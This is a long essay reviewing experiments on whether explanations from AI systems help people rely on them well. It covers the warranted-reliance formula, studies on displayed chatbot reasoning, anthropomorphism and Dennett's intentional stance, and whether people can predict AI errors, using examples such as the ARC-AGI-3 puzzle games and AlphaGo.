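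The public does expect more explanation from machines than from humans. In three further experiments in the supplement to Bonezzi and colleagues' paper, about 600 people rated how far a decision-maker should have to explain what information it used and how it weighed that information. On a scale from 1 to 7, the averages were 5.79 for an algorithm assessing a car thief's risk and 5.17 for a judge, 5.66 for an algorithm screening job candidates and 4.73 for a recruiter, and 5.77 for an algorithm reading scans and 5.43 for a radiologist. But the human averages were all above the middle of the scale, so people wanted explanations from humans too. Having judges, recruiters and doctors explain more could therefore end the double standard, as could having machines explain less.

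Bonezzi and colleagues worry that strict demands could keep out algorithms that are more accurate than the people they would replace. In *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, an article for the British Psychological Society, Young (2022) replies that the public needs clear evidence of that greater accuracy in fields such as hiring and punishment. She also suggests that people may trust a judge without hearing her reasons because becoming one takes many years and much success. An algorithm could earn trust similarly, through a solid record of good decisions.

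People share a background with the humans who judge them, which could be one reason to ask more of machines. A defendant and a judge both know what it is to be frightened, to lie and to regret something, so the defendant can draw on personal experience to get some idea of what the judge will notice. Such projection can mislead, but it can still be better than having nothing to go on. It works less well when the decision depends on training the person lacks, as a radiologist's does. It can also make people trust humans less. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that someone inclined to favour her own ethnic group may expect a recruiter to do the same, and so prefer an algorithm.

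Another difference is that people can question a human decision-maker and hold her responsible. A lawyer can ask a judge to address a point she has ignored, and a higher court can overturn her decision. The stockings experiment weakens this reply, because the judge's answer may not give the real cause of her decision. But her stated reasons are still useful, because a higher court can decide whether they justify the sentence, and lawyers can hold her to them in the next case. A program can't bear responsibility in this way, although the company that sells it and the official who uses it can.

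Scale is a further reason, because a program can repeat the same error across millions of cases, far more than one recruiter's bad habit could affect. Suppose that each of five employers wrongly rejects a good candidate one time in ten. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good candidate is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five use the same program and it gives the same result for that candidate each time, the chance is one in ten.

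Recruiters can share a prejudice, so human errors are not fully independent either, and the contrast is smaller than this suggests. A fault in one program is also easier to correct than the same prejudice in a thousand recruiters. But someone has to find the fault first, and a candidate whom five employers have turned down cannot tell that they all used the same program.

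## Trusting more, and relying well

Explanations are associated with slightly higher trust on average, but people who trust a machine more may not rely on it well. An explanation can lead someone to follow a machine more often and also make more mistakes. Cadario and colleagues' diagram made people more willing to let an algorithm check their skin, but participants never had to decide whether a particular result was right.

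### Four outcomes and a formula

By the standard of warranted reliance, a person can succeed in two ways and fail in two ways:

| | The machine is right | The machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Warranted: she makes the right decision | Unwarranted: she repeats its mistake |
| The person overrides it | Unwarranted: she rejects good advice | Warranted: she corrects its mistake |

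For yes-or-no decisions, three numbers determine how often she ends up right. Let a be the machine's accuracy, g the share of right advice that she follows, and d the share of wrong advice that she overrides. Then:

final accuracy = a·g + (1 − a)·d

The first term covers cases where the machine is right and she follows it, and the second covers cases where it is wrong and she overrides it. The formula works only for yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one. With more options, she could reject one wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

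Suppose a loan officer works with a program that is right in 80 of every 100 cases, so a = 0.80. She follows 90 percent of its right advice, which gives her 72 correct decisions, and overrides half of its wrong advice, which gives her another 10. The bank then adds explanations to the program. She finds them convincing, and now follows 95 percent of the right advice but overrides only a quarter of the wrong advice:

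| | g | d | Agreement with the program | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 0.90 | 0.50 | 82% | 82% |
| With explanations | 0.95 | 0.25 | 91% | 81% |

A manager who counted only how often she agreed with the program would think the explanations had worked, although she now makes one more mistake in every hundred cases. Because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice, her gain of 5 points in g would have made up for a loss of 20 points in d, but she lost 25.

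The formula also shows what happens when an explanation is merely persuasive. Suppose it persuades people to accept the machine's answer in a fixed share of the cases where they would have overridden it, whether or not the machine is right. Their accuracy rises if most of those overrides would have been mistakes, and falls if most would have been corrections. This means accuracy rises only when the machine alone is more accurate than the person using it. The loan officer was right 82 percent of the time with the program, which was right 80 percent of the time alone, so persuasion could only make her less accurate. A colleague who was right 70 percent of the time with the same program would become more accurate without getting any better at noticing its errors.

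### The missing personality score

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, gave people information that a machine lacked, and tested whether they used it less after reading the machine's reasoning. The 752 participants played hiring managers. They saw each candidate's scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and could compare them with ten earlier hiring decisions. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and made a final decision. Each correct decision, first or final, earned them 7.5 cents.

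After 20 candidates, participants began to see a third score, for personality fit, which stood for what a manager learns by meeting someone. The researchers' formula for the right answers gave personality a weight of 1.5, experience 1.2 and education 1. Gemini never received the personality score, and the researchers told participants so. They had chosen the weights so that Gemini would be more accurate than people without the score and less accurate than people with it.

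One group saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. A second group watched one line of reasoning appear word by word, and a third group watched three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Gemini, before people had the personality score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with Gemini, once they had it | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
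| Rise in accuracy once they had it | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups sensibly agreed with Gemini less once they had information it lacked. But agreement fell by 11.5 points in the group that saw no reasoning, and by only about 9 points in the two groups that did. The extra information also improved those two groups' decisions less. Three arguments were no more persuasive than one, although earlier research on persuasion generally found that more elaborate messages persuade better.

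These effects are small. Over 20 candidates, someone who read the extensive reasoning agreed with Gemini about 16.3 times, compared with about 15.5 for someone who read none. The personality score added about 3 correct decisions for someone who read the extensive reasoning and about 3.6 for someone who read none.

The smaller rise in accuracy may also be due to a higher starting point. Chen and colleagues report that seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first half of the experiment, when following Gemini was a good idea. People who start higher have less room to improve, so the smaller rise does not show that they ended up making worse decisions than the group that saw no reasoning. We can't tell from the agreement figures either, because they combine agreement with right and wrong recommendations, so we can't work out g and d from them.

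Gemini's original reasoning was too long to show participants, so the researchers had a language model turn it into a short text. This text gave three reasons for the final decision, in the first person and as if the writer were working things out at that moment. The instructions for the short version ruled out conclusions like "difficult to decide". The test is fairly realistic, because commercial chatbots also show people shortened reasoning. But participants read tidy arguments for a conclusion, and the doubts and changes of direction in the original reasoning might have made them more cautious.

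In one of the paper's examples, a candidate scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The displayed reasoning recommends rejection because an earlier candidate with the same experience and far more education wasn't hired. This comparison is correct and easy to follow. But among the ten earlier decisions, two candidates both scored 3 for education and 2 for experience, and only one was hired. Education and experience can't explain that difference. The displayed reasoning leaves out this pair, which might have reminded a reader how much the missing score could matter.

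### Following right and wrong advice alike

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separately measured how explanations affect g and d. They had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings from a German website, with photographs, specifications and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and half the participants also read an explanation of the advice. Three car experts had decided the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75 percent of the time.

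Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The formula turns these figures into final accuracy:

- without explanations: 0.75 × 0.699 + 0.25 × 0.400 = 62.4%
- with explanations: 0.75 × 0.746 + 0.25 × 0.377 = 65.4%

The explanations made people more accurate, but participants would have been right 75 percent of the time if they had followed all the advice. They overrode it in 30.5 percent of cases, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Almost anything that made them override less would have improved their results, even an instruction to trust the computer.

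Mishra and colleagues detected no difference in how explanations affected people's responses to right and wrong advice. But each person saw only about four wrong recommendations, so explanations could have helped people tell right advice from wrong by an amount too small for the experiment to detect.

The experiment also varied whether people saw two further verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. When these two verdicts agreed, seeing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8 to 80.0 percent, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. Accuracy on these cars still rose by 3.8 percentage points.

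They seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model. In this experiment, the researchers had made the advice right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference to what people did.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations told people how the system had reached its advice without giving them new evidence about the car. They compare this with a 2021 study in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people how a model made its prediction could make them less likely to notice its large errors. People apparently paid attention to the model's reasoning instead of the case itself. That study predates chatbots that explain their answers in fluent prose, but the problem seems to persist.

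Across many experiments, explanations add little to accuracy. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles. In a comparison of 7,706 participants, people who received an AI's advice with an explanation did better than people who received the advice alone by 0.09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the used-car experiment, where people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, an effect of that size would mean about one more correct decision in a hundred.

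Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.05 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) in the studies with the lowest risk of bias and 0.28 in those with the highest. People given both advice and an explanation outperformed people given no help by 0.52 standard deviations. The two comparisons draw on different studies, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other, but most of the benefit evidently comes from the advice.

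Haag's review covers explanations that show which facts counted most, present similar cases, or describe what would have changed the result. No type did significantly better than the others. The review does not cover the written reasoning of language models. It also measures accuracy rather than reliance, so an average close to zero can mean that explanations barely changed people's decisions or that gains in g and losses in d cancelled out. For example, the loan officer's accuracy changed by one point even though her agreement with the program changed by nine.

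### What makes an explanation persuasive

If people were good at judging explanations, they could take a poor one as a sign that the advice was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied which explanations persuaded experienced trivia players. Teams drawn from 23 players first agreed on an answer to each question. They then saw answers from two AI systems, each with an explanation and a confidence score, before giving a final answer. The researchers measured 57 features of every explanation and tested how well each one predicted whether the AI's answer was right and, separately, whether the team chose it.

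The AI's answers tended to be right when its explanations showed an understanding of the question (which alone predicted whether the AI was right with 76 percent accuracy) and reasoned coherently (72 percent). The best predictors of what people chose were more superficial, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70 percent) and how similar its wording was (66 percent on one measure and 63 on another). The only feature among the top six on both lists was how well the explanation grounded its answer in evidence.

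The result is a correlation, so it doesn't show that quotations fooled the players. When the researchers coded the reasons teams gave while revising their answers, explanations accounted for only 4.4 percent of decisions, compared with 54.8 percent for agreement between the AI systems and 35.0 percent for the players' own knowledge. The players also relied on the systems well. Their final answers were right 81.7 percent of the time, up from 42.8 percent for their first answers, and they gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7 percent of the time. A language model rated the explanations for understanding and coherence, and people may not have been able to judge these qualities during a game.

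People with less expertise may hardly read the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out, saw advice that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option in one written explanation. Of the participants who received that explanation, 87 percent missed the instruction.

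The advice in that case matched everyone's first choice, which probably explains much of the inattention. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on advice that matched their own choice as on advice that didn't. This saves time, but it makes people least likely to read an explanation when they and the machine have made the same mistake.

When the machine's advice contradicted their first choice, people with no experience of AI who received explanations in full sentences switched to its answer 76.7 percent of the time if it was right and 73.3 percent of the time if it was wrong. People with experience switched less often, at 51.1 and 36.9 percent, but were better at telling right advice from wrong.

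Other participants received the same kind of information as a bar chart or as coloured highlighting in a table. Compared with no explanation, full sentences multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5, whereas highlighting had no clear effect. The form of an explanation can therefore persuade people independently of its content. However, Spillner and colleagues looked for these patterns after their original plan for the data had failed, so the figures need to be tested again in a new study.

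An explanation may also make a person less likely to accept a machine's wrong advice in one way and more likely in another. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether various cars were worth more than $15,000, and gave about half of them explanations of an AI's advice. The explanations made the system seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent were less likely to give up a right answer for the machine's wrong one, after the researchers controlled for other attitudes. But they also thought the system was more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and people with either of these attitudes gave up right answers more often.

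That would fit a person who learns something useful from an explanation and then relaxes because the machine seems to be handling the task well. But Matschak and colleagues measured these attitudes in a questionnaire after the task and did not vary them, so they can't be sure which caused which. They also altered the input data to provoke errors that people could notice, because their system was otherwise right 98 percent of the time. The rare errors that such an accurate system makes on unaltered data would be harder to catch.

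### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

An explanation helps people rely well on advice if it lets them test that advice. Suppose explanations let the loan officer catch 80 percent of the program's wrong advice while still following 90 percent of its right advice. Her accuracy would rise from 82 to 88 percent, but her agreement with the program would fall from 82 to 76 percent. A manager who wanted her to trust the program more might consider the explanations a failure.

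Such a test is useful only if it takes less work than the original task. Suppose a program reports that 8,633 is not a prime number. A person could check this by dividing 8,633 by each prime up to 89, which might take 24 divisions. But if the program's explanation is that 8,633 is 89 × 97, one multiplication is enough. The multiplication settles the question however the program found the two factors, so the explanation doesn't need to be faithful.

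Now suppose the program reports that 8,647 is prime because no smaller number except 1 divides it. This explanation is true and even easier to understand, but the reader must still do all 24 divisions to check it. She may feel that she understands both answers equally well, but only the first explanation saved her any work.

Mishra and colleagues cite a similar argument by Fok and Weld, that explanations are most useful when they help people confirm or reject an answer. In the hiring experiment, participants could confirm an explanation's claim that an earlier candidate with more education had been turned down, but they could not tell from this whether to hire the present candidate, whose personality score might outweigh everything else. Many decisions about people are similarly hard to check, because no short calculation proves that someone will do well in a job or repay a loan.

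A partial check can still be valuable, like the bank customer's discovery of a car loan that she had already paid off.

### When an explanation exposes an inconsistency

People can sometimes see that an explanation conflicts with itself, with the answer or with something they already know. CK, the Austrian phone customer, noticed such a conflict without knowing the company's formula.

In one of Gor and colleagues' trivia games, a team had to name the element midway between boron (number 5) and fluorine (number 9) in the periodic table. The answer is nitrogen, number 7. One of the team's AI teammates answered carbon, with 93 percent confidence. Its explanation used the right method but contained an arithmetic error that anyone following the steps could find. Without the explanation, the team would have seen only a wrong answer and a high confidence score. But the team had already answered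 nitrogen, and its other AI teammate agreed, so the explanation may not have affected its final answer.

Mishra and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. Warranted reliance requires this selectivity, and few other kinds of explanation have achieved it in the experiments described here. But people can only detect a mistake this way if it makes the explanation inconsistent. A system that starts from a false claim can reason from it without contradicting itself. Editing can also remove inconsistencies, as it may have done in the hiring experiment, where the instructions called for three reasons that all supported the decision.

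### When an explanation points to evidence

An explanation can also point people to evidence they can judge for themselves. Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often. In one case, one of two AI teammates agreed with the players' guess with 95 percent confidence, while the other suggested a different answer with 80 percent confidence. The players preferred the second explanation because it cited the text of the question, and they switched to the right answer.

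Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill never produces as much energy as its construction used. Participants could open two documents on which the AI had based each verdict. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only a sentence giving the verdict and the certainty score.

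People used correct verdicts 73.4 percent of the time and wrong ones 35.7 percent of the time. The gap was much narrower in the used-car experiment, where people with explanations followed 74.6 percent of the correct advice and 62.3 percent of the wrong advice. But the tasks were very different, and the option of doing more research made it easy to reject a verdict without committing to the opposite answer.

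The type of explanation made no detectable difference to how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. The documents seem to have mattered more, since participants reported using them in 67.8 percent of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But everyone had access to them, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them.

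Some participants used the explanations and documents together to check whether the AI had correctly interpreted what it cited. One wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". Others trusted evidence for weak reasons. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some people took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable.

Evidence also has to be easy to reach. In earlier systems, only 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on links to outside sources, according to Warren and colleagues. In their own experiment, the documents opened on the same page, and all but three participants looked at some of them. Of the participants who received no real explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with only 55 to 57 percent of those who received one. Skipping a document saves time when the explanation summarises it correctly, but readers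 who skip it cannot discover errors in the summary.

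## Imagining the machine as a faster human

When people can't check a machine's advice against evidence, many judge it as they would a person's advice. They expect the machine to work faster than a person but to find similar things easy or hard and to make similar mistakes. This is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental traits to something that is not human. The argument for legible decisions assumes that these expectations predict a machine's mistakes well enough.

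### Why people reach for the human model

In 2007 the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three causes of anthropomorphism. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so that knowledge comes to mind when they meet something unfamiliar (elicited agent knowledge). They want to predict and control the things around them, and treating a thing as a person gives them a starting point (effectance motivation). They also want company, so a lonely person is more likely to see a mind in a gadget (sociality motivation). All three causes apply to chatbots, which answer in sentences, work in ways that few users can follow, and are available to talk at any hour.

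*The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) tested whether giving a car human features makes people trust it more. The researchers put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and some had the same self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a woman's voice. People trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car, even though the name and voice gave no information about how well it drove. They also blamed Iris less for a simulated crash that was another driver's fault.

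Text alone can have a similar effect. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people translations from a plain-text tool with no face, voice or personality. For simple stories, people preferred the translations that kept more of the original. They also rated the tool behind those translations as more intelligent, trustworthy and capable of humanlike understanding and planning, though only the text differed. For complex literary prose, ratings of the two kinds of translation did not reliably differ.

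### Watching a chatbot "think"

Many chatbots now display a passage of "thinking" in the first person before they answer. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. One group saw only the chatbot's advice. The others first saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds, which stressed either emotional support or expert knowledge. These were the average ratings:

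| | No thinking | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 35.2 | 49.1 | 39.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |

The researchers generated the thinking with one prompt and the advice with another that was the same for every group, so the thinking did not record how the chatbot arrived at its advice. Even so, the supportive version made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive, and the expert version raised its score for understanding and trust by about 10 points. One participant felt that "it was deliberating my circumstances and took time to answer me mindfully". Others found the display fake or irritating.

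The differences in competence ratings could be due to chance. The score for understanding and trust combines three questions about whether the chatbot understood the user with only one about trust, so it doesn't show how much trust itself rose. No one had to decide whether a piece of advice was wrong.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that displays of reasoning invite people to hand over their judgment. A chatbot that seems to reason looks capable of making a decision. People defer to it when they also believe that it knows better than they do, and machines already have a reputation for precision and objectivity. The ability to think isn't enough by itself, since people don't ask a passer-by to calculate a drug dose. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should keep written reasoning as a technical aid, but that asking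 models to give users reasons should be actively discouraged.

Lack and colleagues argue this without testing it in an experiment, and they describe some of their evidence of deference as anecdotal. They do cite a study in which an explanation contradicted known medical facts and some participants responded that "the model must know something I don't". Matschak and colleagues found that people more often gave in to wrong advice from a system they thought competent, which also supports part of the argument. But Cox and colleagues did not find that a thinking display makes a chatbot seem more competent, so the belief that it knows better may have to come from something else, such as its reputation.

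### Dennett's defence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers the best defence of treating a machine as if it had a mind. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes three ways to predict what something will do. We can use its physics, as with a falling stone, or its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. We can also take what he calls the intentional stance, in which we assume the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

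Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations, but she can assume that it "wants" to win and "sees" that her queen is undefended, and so predict that it will take the queen. Dennett thinks that if such predictions are reliable, she is right to say the program has beliefs and goals, whatever is inside it. On this view, a user who says that a chatbot "thinks I'm asking about the other Paris" isn't mistaken, as long as this description helps him predict what it will do next.

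The intentional stance doesn't fully support picturing the machine as a faster human, though. The chess player's prediction would work equally well for a program that chose its moves in a way no person ever has. It doesn't help her identify the positions the program will misjudge. The stance is least helpful for predicting errors because it assumes that the system acts sensibly.

When the intentional stance fails, Dennett advises going back to the design. ChatGPT, for example, became known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". No plausible belief or goal explains that mistake, but the design suggests a cause, since a language model receives text as tokens rather than single letters.

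The picture of a faster human therefore needs evidence of its own. It makes at least three predictions that researchers can test:

- What is hard for people is hard for the machine.
- The machine's errors are ones a person might make.
- Skill at one task implies skill at the next.

### Is what is hard for people hard for machines?

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave 414 problems from an international school mathematics test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82 percent right and people averaged 67 percent, but ChatGPT did worse than people on the problems people found easy. Overall, a problem's difficulty for people did not correlate with whether ChatGPT solved it.

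The researchers then paid 911 other people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected more failures on the problems that people find hard. Predicted success fell about half as steeply with difficulty for ChatGPT as for a person, so people made some allowance for the difference between the two, but accurate predictions for ChatGPT would hardly have fallen at all.

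ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests newer models on puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. People could solve every game, but the best score by a leading AI model was 0.37 percent in the first results in March 2026 and about 0.5 percent after a revision in April.

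These figures exaggerate the gap, because The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* points out that people and models are not on the same scale. A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs:

score = (human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human baseline is the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player needs 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 100, the model scores 1 percent. By the same formula, a person who needed 14 actions would score only 51 percent. The designers also look for puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The games can therefore show that such gaps between people and models exist, but not how common they are.

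Models were meanwhile making progress in research mathematics. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credited its model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had worked on since the 1970s. The conjecture is that any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. The same model scored 7.8 percent on the benchmark's puzzle games. We would expect a person who could solve that problem to manage the games too.

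OpenAI was also puzzled, and traced part of the cause to the official test software, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, the score rose to 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted such general settings as fair if developers report them along with the cost. Someone who pictured the model as a human player could easily have missed the problem, because a person remembers why she made her last move.

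By September the scores had changed completely:

| 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model tested | Standard | about 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning kept (OpenAI's test) | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Reasoning kept | 99.9% |

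GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels in the ARC-AGI-3 games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These games are no longer an example of something people can do and the best models can't. OpenAI also reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems.

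The order of events still counts against the prediction, because anyone who used human difficulty as a guide in March would have expected models to master the games long before they solved open problems in mathematics. The set-up also still matters a great deal. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with its reasoning effort set to "none", as long as the software preserved its earlier work, which is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard set-up. For a person, trying harder would normally matter more than the software around the game.

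### Are its errors ones a person might make?

Some of a machine's errors look nothing like a person's, and people can draw the wrong conclusion from them. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting, had misunderstood the question. Some misunderstandings were ones a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others were stranger, such as answering the same question with advice on baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

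The stranger errors reduced trust by 75 percent more than the more reasonable ones did. Afterwards, 39 percent of the parents who had seen the stranger errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 percent of the other parents. If a person answered a question about car seats by talking about baby food, it would suggest that he wasn't listening or knew nothing about car seats. But parents couldn't reliably judge the chatbot, Dewey, by such an answer, because it gave highly useful answers to most questions.

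But people don't always punish strange errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. But it was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

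Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a machine making different errors from a person's if they can see the pattern in them. In their experiment the diagrams ran from simple to complex or the reverse, so a tool that failed on the simple ones was easy to figure out. A parent who sees Dewey confuse car seats with baby food can't learn a pattern like that. If this is right, people need a machine's errors to be predictable, and resembling a person is only one way to make them so.

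Choices with no right answer show more directly how people use themselves as a guide. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make decisions about risk, waiting for money, sharing and strategy, and then to predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People's individual predictions also leaned towards their own choices. The researchers describe this with a formula:

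predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

Here ρ measures how far people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how much of the AI's real difference from people they anticipate. An unbiased prediction would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose people invest €60 of €100 on average, the AI invests €90, and a cautious user would invest €20. If ρ is 0.4 and r is 0.3, she expects the AI to invest 8 + 36 + 9 = €53. She might let it invest for her and end up with far more at risk than she expected.

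In Bonezzi and colleagues' experiment, people projected little onto an algorithm, but He and colleagues found that people projected their own choices onto GPT-4o about as much as onto other people. Perhaps people project more easily onto a chatbot that acts for a user than onto a program that scores prisoners. Also, the first experiment measured people's feeling of understanding, while the second measured their predictions.

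Projection worked better with humans, whose choices people predicted substantially more accurately than they predicted GPT-4o's. Experience with AI didn't make their predictions of it more accurate. A newer model might choose more like people do, which would improve predictions on average. But if two users with opposite tastes each expect the same model to choose as they would, at least one of them will be wrong.

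### Does skill at one task imply skill at the next?

We usually expect someone who knows calculus to know arithmetic. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such inferences about language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed related and collected 18,972 examples.

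Some of the inferences were reasonable but wrong. People who saw the model Llama-2 correctly track three football players as they swapped positions became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical problem, but it failed. They also became more confident that it could do a simple sum after it had worked out an economic quantity, but it failed at that too.

A more capable model can be less useful to its users. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it ten arithmetic problems and gets ten right answers. If she assumes the second model can do all mathematics and gives it ten problems each in arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus, she gets ten wrong answers out of thirty.

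To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a small language model to predict people's beliefs and compared them with the answers of eight systems. They scored each belief as follows:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the predicted belief that the system will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α sets how much wrong answers count. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the highest score, 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for someone who uses a system only when at least 99 percent sure it will be right, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392. The gap is small and comes from simulated beliefs about models that are now old, so it is better evidence that the problem can occur than of how serious it is today.

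Dreyfuss and Raux found that a human-like presentation encourages the same mistake. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between ChatGPT and a human to solve problems from two sets. ChatGPT solved 66 percent of each set. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy set and 23 percent of the hard set, so it was best to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to ChatGPT. With ten problems of each type, that would yield about 14.4 right answers, compared with 13.2 from ChatGPT alone.

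After 60 choices with feedback, 34 percent of the people who saw ChatGPT with a name and a typing effect gave it everything, compared with 15 percent of those who saw it presented as a "black box". Fifty-five percent found the best plan with the human-like version, and 73 percent found it with the black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the true difference could be considerably larger or smaller.

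People also carry their expectations between very different tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. When someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because systems that do well at one task often do well at others, and a new user has little else to go on. But people also adjusted their estimates only about half as far as the evidence warranted.

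The puzzle games show how wrong such expectations can be. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using software people had written for one game, scored 97.1 percent on that game and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill evidently came from the software. Opus 5 later did far better on the official games without such help. However, in a separate private test described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before its first move, yet did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

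### When a machine succeeds by unfamiliar means

A machine's decision can also be right but look wrong to people. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On its 37th move in the second game, it placed a stone where experts would hardly ever play at that stage, and commentators suspected a mistake. The program estimated that a human would play the move about one time in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one. A professional with the power to override the program might well have rejected the move.

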